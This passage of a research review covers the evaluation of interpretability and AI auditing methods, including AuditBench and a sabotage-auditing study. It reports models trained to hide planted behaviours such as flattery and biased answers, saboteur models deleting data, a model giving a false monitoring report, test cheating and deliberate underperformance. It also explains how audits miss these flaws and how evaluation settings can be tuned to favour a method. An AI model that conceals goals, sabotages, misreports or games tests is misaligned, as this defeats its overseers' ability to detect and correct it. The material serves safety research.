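Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could take the auditors' place. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. When another agent combined the findings of many agents working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. An agent remembers nothing from earlier runs, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like, add or remove one tool, and see whether the success rate changes.

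But Anthropic had only one good model for open-ended audits and used it both to improve the agents and to test them. Marks calls this "a massive no-no". Reusing the model this way is riskier than in most benchmarks, because the hardest part of an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher who knows that a model sabotages the training of its successors may unintentionally write instructions that point the agent towards sabotage.

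### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of models to audit. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

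Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. According to the benchmark's announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal the behaviour. One method used only examples of successful concealment. A second also penalized confessions, and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, giving 56 models.

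The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if another language model judges any of the ten to be right. This measures how often the auditor catches the flaw, but not how many false alarms it raises.

The agent can always chat with the model and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 tool sets, it also gets one of these:

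- **Prefilling.** The agent writes the first words of the model's answer.
- **User sampling.** The model writes a message as if it were the user.
- **Text completion.** The model continues a piece of raw text, without the usual chat format.
- **Petri.** The agent reads reports on 50 conversations from Petri, an automated testing program.
- **Scaffolded versions** of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent gets all the results at once.
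- **Interpretability tools.** There are five: SAE latents, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words), activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations), and steering with either of two directions. One direction is meant to make the model more honest, and the other to make it answer as it does after a prefilled confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with every tool set, which makes 11,648 audits. These are some of the results, averaged over all 56 models:

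| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The March 2026 announcement gave a figure of about 37% for the agent without extra tools, but the revised paper gives 35.5%. The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Their lead also comes from the scaffolding, since the plain versions did no better than ordinary chat.

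Success rates varied widely between the models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups are the same size, so it averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce parts of them when it continues a raw text, so the tool's success partly depends on how the researchers planted the flaw.

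The planted flaws were hardest to find in models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### What the interpretability tools added

The interpretability tools helped with the easiest group, the models trained on documents without a penalty for confessing. They succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty did about 11 points worse than ordinary chat in this group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other form of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little. The interpretability tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations without the penalty, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average on both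 groups trained with it.

In one case, SAE latents clearly helped. A model trained on documents had learned to criticize specific proposals to regulate AI. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, the agent saw active latents related to AI governance and regulation, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so a comparison with ordinary chat alone would have made the case for SAEs look stronger than it was.

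Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, aren't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, from 2025, in which auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Good evidence and wrong guesses

The researchers also tested each tool without the investigating agent. They ran the tool on a fixed set of prompts, showed the output to a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

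Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied opening words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding solves this by generating many different prompts automatically.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. When the agent read the Petri reports, it put about a third as many questions of its own to the model. With the reports, in 41 of 64 runs it discovered that a model deferred too much to users, up from 17 without them, but in only 37 did it discover a model's concern for animal welfare, down from 60.

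Finally, a clue is easier to recognize when you already know what the planted flaw is. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE showed a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

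The gap is a good reason not to judge a tool only by whether its output contains a clue. But it also means AuditBench scores a tool together with the agent that uses it. A low score for SAEs could mean that their latents contain little information about the flaw, or that Claude Haiku 4.5 is bad at interpreting them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, so the ranking of tools could change even if the tools stay the same.

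### One number for the whole subfield

In 2025, before AuditBench, Marks argued that researchers should measure progress in auditing by the success rate of auditing agents. People who design neural networks try to lower prediction error, and people who work on performance try to make models run faster, but alignment researchers have no such number to improve. Marks thinks this makes it hard to tell which approaches are working, leaves newcomers unsure what to do, and gives a few prominent people too much influence. He proposed that auditing researchers see their job as building tools that raise agents' success rates on a standard set of tests.

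One of his examples is model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model. Marks would test a diffing method by giving it to an agent and measuring whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that training on insecure code has made a model behave badly in general. Researchers might otherwise check whether the differences the method reports look right. He didn't think the existing tests were good enough yet, and claimed only that the measure had "the right shape".

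In the comments on Marks's post, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. Like the critics of proxy tasks, he argued that nobody can specify in advance which problems a major advance will solve, and that AI researchers already pursue numbers at the expense of explanations. He thought newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing. He also argued that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people.

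Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that he was proposing a particular metric and that Ngo hadn't shown it was a bad one. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to prove that an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

AuditBench has since provided a more specific argument of the kind Marks asked for. Researchers could raise the overall success rate by getting better at making models repeat their training documents. That would help with half of the benchmark's models, but perhaps not with a model that picked up a flaw in some other way. This problem is easy to see because Sheshadri and colleagues reported the four groups separately, but a single overall rate would hide it.

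Roger objected instead that building good test models was more valuable than running agents on them. He expected most auditing methods to succeed either almost never or almost always on a given model. He thought the important advances would be methods that make an obvious difference, as searching the training data had done, and that raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% mattered much less. Marks agreed that building the models is the hard part, but said a researcher needs agents in order to repeat the test during a project. He also took intermediate scores more seriously than Roger did.

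The AI regulation example mostly fits Roger's prediction, since the success rate was 1 in 16 without extra tools and 14 or 15 in 16 with each of the three best. The SAE's success rate of 8 in 16 doesn't fit. Roger also expected a method's performance to vary greatly from one test model to another, and AuditBench strongly supports this.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, was most concerned that the test models would be too different from dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so talking to them works very well, but he doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, AuditBench's ranking could be misleading for those systems, because it favours tools that get models to talk. He also pointed out that a tool may help an AI agent by saving it effort, but hardly help a person who could simply try harder.

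Marks accepted much of this. He confirmed that good test models are hard to build and listed building more realistic ones among the most important next steps. Sheshadri and colleagues give another reason for caution: training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out.

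Another commenter doubted that even a perfect score would be reassuring. An audit that found every planted flaw could still miss a kind of flaw in a new model that nobody had thought to plant, and a capable model might exploit the auditors' blind spots.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Marks thinks it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws, because researchers might develop techniques that work only on those. He suggested testing agents on models that companies have already released and checking their findings against the problems that users discovered. An agent might have to find the cheating on programming tasks in Claude Sonnet 3.7, or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o.

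Such an answer key would be incomplete, since users may have missed some problems. The agent might also have read about the well-known problems during training, just as a language model can recall the published IOI circuit without having to find it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, kept the planted flaws but made the audit more realistic. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, as it would before a release. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

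The researcher classified all five correctly, but the automated reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements of intent to sabotage Anthropic. The software lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

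Some of that other bad behaviour came from the two models that nobody had trained as saboteurs. One of them, asked to monitor another AI system, gave a clearly false report. The researcher found no second clear example and judged the model less than 50% likely to be a saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues could confirm that it was not a saboteur because they had trained it themselves, but in a real audit the question would have remained open.

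## Which measures were adopted, gamed or dropped, and what research followed them

Most measures of explanations, like audits of real models, have no independent answer to check against, but researchers have adopted many of them. The table compares the eight kinds of measure. The last column is a judgement based on recent papers.

| Measure | What it tests | Source of ground truth | Adoption | Main known failure | Standing in late 2026 |
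|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization tests | Whether a saliency map changes when the weights or training labels are random | A random network has learned nothing to explain | Routine in papers on new saliency methods | The task and the similarity measure can decide the result | A minimum requirement, not a ranking |
| Removal scores | How much the output changes without the parts marked as important | The model's output on altered inputs | The most popular faithfulness scores for saliency maps | Rankings depend on what fills the gaps | Standard but disputed |
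| Prediction by people | Whether explanations help people predict a model | The model's real outputs | Rare | Small samples, and tasks people can solve by elimination | Respected but uncommon |
| Circuit scores and MIB | Whether a circuit or variable accounts for a behaviour | The model's behaviour, plus a few networks with known circuits | A shared task and an open leaderboard | Scores depend on the ablation, and one rewards overshooting the model | In active use |
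| Automated explanation scores | Whether a description predicts when a neuron or latent is active | Recorded activations | Built into Delphi, Neuronpedia and SAEBench | High scores for random networks and for rules that ignore the description | Widely used, but in need of controls |
| SAE scores | How well an SAE reconstructs activations and separates concepts | Labelled texts and the model's outputs | SAEBench is the usual choice | Two of its measures are unreliable | In use, with calls to drop those two |
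| Practical tasks with baselines | Whether a tool beats a simple method | Task labels or a language model's ratings | Later papers on probing and steering reuse the tasks | A useful tool may still give unfaithful explanations | Central to Google DeepMind's strategy |
| Auditing games | Whether auditors find a planted flaw | The change researchers made to the model | A few research groups | Results depend on how researchers planted the flaw | New and still developing |

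### How widely researchers use them

The randomization paper by Adebayo and colleagues is much cited, but one review found few papers that used its tests. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked it tenth in influence among papers from NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine learning conference. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, which reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020, lists only five that used the weight test and three that used the label test. It lists 31 that removed or added parts of the input step by step, and about 60 that compared explanations with what people expected to see.

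The weight test was only two years old at the end of that period, and many later papers include it. The most common test in those years compared an explanation with people's expectations. This measures the explanation's plausibility but can't establish its faithfulness.

Download counts roughly indicate how many people use the software. pepy.tech's *quantus* page lists 95,235 downloads of the Quantus library, 1,385 of them in the latest 30 days. These include reinstalls by automated systems, so the number of users is smaller. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page listed 16,800 downloads in one month of 2025 for SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs. The two libraries deal with different kinds of explanation, but the figures fit the general impression that more people produce explanations than test them.

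Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues invite other researchers to add tests to it. MIB has a smaller following. Four teams entered its 2025 competition, and Arad and colleagues have kept the leaderboard open since. Researchers have developed more ways to score explanations without settling on a standard one. By October 2025, *Circuit Insights* had listed four families of scores, based on simulated activations, a language model's judgements, artificial examples and effects on the studied model's output.

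Researchers rarely abandon a measure completely. Some still use ROAR despite its known faults. Chanin wants researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* advises against relying on fuzzing alone. Both recommendations are from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether many people will follow them.

### Why convenient measures spread

The measures that spread most need few resources and no human participants. Suh and colleagues found tests with people in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation methods and found the same preference for automatic tests, although one survey reported that tests of how well people perform with an AI system dominated.

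Ready-made code also helps a measure get adopted. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, many proposed measures exist only as definitions, with no software to compute them. One of the surveys counted close to a hundred measures and found papers using the same name for different calculations. Researchers who want to compare their results with earlier work have good reason to choose a measure that a library already includes.

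Packaging a test can also change what people use it to measure. Kantamneni and colleagues built their 113 probing datasets to find out whether SAEs were better than methods that use the raw activations. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* package on PyPI now offers the same tasks for testing any SAE that SAELens can load. Someone who uses it only to compare SAEs learns which SAE is best, but not whether a simpler method would do better.

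Convenience seems to explain how widely a measure spreads much better than it explains how good the measure is. Of the SAE measures that Chanin audited, the packaged probing test is the most reliable, while SCR and TPP came in the same convenient software and did badly.

Publishing the code and data also makes mistakes easier to find. Chanin could run SAEBench repeatedly on one SAE because the software and the SAEs were public, and Chen could find the flaw in fuzzing because Neuronpedia had stored the results of old runs. We know more about the flaws of popular measures partly because more people have examined them, which complicates any comparison with obscure ones.

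### Three kinds of gaming

"Gaming" a measure can mean deliberately manipulating it, reporting the score that makes one's own method look best, or, when a whole community does it, repeatedly selecting whatever scores best on a noisy proxy. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

For deliberate manipulation, there is good evidence that it would work. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three saliency methods by removing pixels from handwritten digits. They then changed only what replaced the missing pixels. Lower scores are better:

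| Method | Random noise as filler | Blur as filler |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The gradient ranks first and LRP last when the filler is noise, but LRP ranks first when the filler is blur. Both fillers are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to object to either.

The researchers turned this into a recipe. Someone who wants method m to win lists the settings that reviewers would accept, then searches for the setting a that maximizes

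score of m under a − sum of the other methods' scores under a,

when higher scores are better. The best setting may improve m, make its rivals look worse, or do both. Removal scores are especially vulnerable because they require at least three such choices, including how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with and how to combine the results into one number. With four acceptable options for each, there would be 64 versions of the test. Scores that check whether a map falls on the right object have one setting or none, which leaves much less to manipulate.

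Wickstrøm and colleagues demonstrated an attack but didn't show that anyone had used it in a published comparison. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) also warns that people can adjust a test's settings to get the result they want, or tune explanations to score well without reflecting the model. It adds that this can happen unintentionally.

Papers sometimes highlight scores that favour their own methods. Some papers on saliency methods argue for the removal score on which their own method leads, and MAttr took first place on the MIB leaderboard with a score that rewards circuits for overshooting the model. The results are public, but the reasons for choosing a score usually aren't. We can only suspect that researchers chose these scores because they were favourable, since someone who believes that deletion is the better test would emphasize it too.

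Researchers can also be misled when nobody has chosen a score in bad faith. Chanin describes how this could happen with SAEs when a paper compares small changes to a design and reports which did best, and later papers build on the winner. If four variants are equally good and a researcher tests each once, one will still appear to be an improvement by chance. With normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation above the variants' true quality.

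Chanin's audit shows that these conditions exist. On several SAEBench measures, including sparse probing with one latent, a different one of four variants scored best with each of three training seeds. The audit doesn't establish that any particular published design won by luck, since some designs differ by far more than the noise.

Google DeepMind's own account of its work on SAE reconstruction is the best evidence that a research community followed a poor proxy. Karvonen and colleagues also found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Noise in the reconstruction proxy was a smaller problem than researchers no longer asking what it was meant to measure.

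Researchers have proposed some partial remedies. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods under many acceptable settings and combining the ranks, so that no single setting decides the winner. Gipiškis and Kurasova want every new measure to come with a short form that includes a "gaming risk" field. In their example for the deletion score, the risk is that a map selects pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. Filling in the form won't prevent that, but it would give reviewers something specific to check.

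### What changed researchers' plans

Only a few researchers have said that a measure changed what they worked on. The clearest case is Google DeepMind, which cut back its SAE research because SAEs performed poorly against baselines. The team behind SoLU lost confidence in quick ratings of neurons. At least one saliency method was designed around the randomization tests, as the title of its paper, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, shows.

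Other changes came after a measure but may have had different causes. Goodfire's researchers returned to neurons after many negative results about SAEs, but they based their case mainly on how interpretable neurons are in newer models. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list research built around proxy tasks as one of six orientations in the field, alongside the ambition to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's strategy may have contributed to the proxy-task research, but so may the growing demand for practical safety tools.

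The same caution applies to the early calls for rigour. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* found that between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers that supported a new method only with selected examples fell, and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly. Lipton had hoped for these trends, as had Doshi-Velez and Kim. But the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%, although Doshi-Velez and Kim had made tests with people central to their proposal.

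Suh and colleagues found another sign that researchers can endorse human testing without doing more of it. A 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues, which criticized the field for not testing explanations on people, gained about 15 citations in 2018–2019 and about 100 in 2023–2024. Among the papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human evaluation, 11 cited it, and six of those (55%) had tested people, compared with 54% of all the relevant papers in the group. Eleven papers are too few to rule out a modest effect, but they show no sign of a large one.

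### Influence outside the field

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied whether interpretability research affects what other researchers do in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with human language. They collected 185,384 papers, made up of papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

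A few famous papers can dominate a citation count, so researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen paper from one subfield has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another. In 2023, interpretability papers had more citations than machine translation papers in 57.1% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but the same was true of other subfields.

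The survey suggests that interpretability's influence goes beyond citations. Of the respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said the research had given them ideas, and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought that without it, progress in the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may read only the best papers.

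An automatic classifier labelled 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield as drawing heavily on at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that highly influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. They found more direct effects among less-cited papers. About a third of the 456 outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods.

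These results apply to interpretability broadly defined. Mosbach and colleagues included studies of models' behaviour and left out the machine learning conferences and blogs where much of the research on circuits and SAEs appears. The survey respondents were volunteers, and 41% were PhD students. So the study is good evidence that analysing language models has influenced other researchers, but weak evidence about the methods that most of the eight measures were designed to test. When respondents were asked what the field was missing, 10% of the answers mentioned a lack of reliable methods and uncertainty about how to evaluate the work.

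Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that people underrate what the field has already contributed. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better ImageNet classifier by using a new way to visualize what a network responds to. The discovery of induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also credits interpretability with improvements to steering and image models, and says the list could be much longer.

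The examples are good evidence that interpretability has sometimes improved models. But Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about any particular method. In the ImageNet case, researchers could tell that the analysis had helped because the classifier became more accurate, so they didn't need to score the explanation itself. Performance can measure success in this way when the aim is to improve a model, but not when the aim is to find out whether a model is hiding something.

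Potts is much less positive about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he had no safety success story to point to. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning. Anthropic's later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, comes closer to what Potts was asking for.

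### A missing scoreboard

Without a shared benchmark, interpretability researchers also need to work more carefully. People who try to make models more capable can test ideas quickly and with weak statistics, because public benchmarks soon expose most of the bad ones. Interpretability researchers often have the same training and habits but no comparable way to catch their mistakes. Saliency maps, studies of single neurons and SAEs attracted great enthusiasm before stricter tests showed that some findings were wrong or held only in special cases.

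Without such a check, researchers may not notice that their methods have failed. Researchers once applied standard neuroscience methods, including ablation, to the 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The results looked plausible but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

Researchers have built tests with known answers, such as InterpBench and AuditBench, to try to supply the missing check. But a network trained to have a chosen mechanism or flaw may not resemble an ordinary one. The tests are still well worth having, but a higher score on them is weaker evidence of progress than a higher score on ImageNet was for image classifiers. Marks and Ngo disagree about a single success rate for auditing partly for this reason.

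### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes borrowing safeguards from statistics instead. It asks researchers to specify three things: which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives),

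where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Many existing scores fit this form. For circuit faithfulness, the explanations are parts of the network, the questions ask what happens when everything else is ablated, and D compares the outputs.

The choice of questions can determine whether there is a single best explanation. Take again a model in which two groups of components, A and B, can each produce the answer "Mary" on their own. One explanation is that only A can do this, and another is that either group can. Researchers first ask what the model will answer if they ablate B. Both explanations correctly predict "Mary", so both have an error of 0. Researchers then ask what happens if they ablate A instead. The model still answers "Mary", but the first explanation predicts that it will fail. If a wrong prediction counts as 1, the first explanation's average error rises to 0.5, while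 the second's stays at 0. If researchers had asked only the first question, they would have had no grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

The paper separates this problem from three others that also produce false findings. An estimate can vary with the data or the random seed, all the explanations considered can fit poorly, or the measurement can fail to test the claim, as when researchers treat a probe's success as proof that the network uses a concept. Of these three, more data helps only with the first.

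Researchers should also run the same analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question. If B such networks produce k results at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe detects sentiment with 70% accuracy in a trained model. If none of 20 randomized networks reaches 70%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result is no longer convincing, even though 70% is well above chance. Some of these controls require only one run of the model, for instance after randomly rotating the activations of one layer.

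The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as comparing a probe with one trained on a random network, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics. The paper partly agrees with those who would judge explanations simply by whether they are useful, but it points out that a practical benchmark can also mislead if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty.

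The proposal doesn't cover studies of what people understand or exploratory research, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It also can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, but it requires them to state which questions they chose so that readers can judge whether a different choice would have changed the result.
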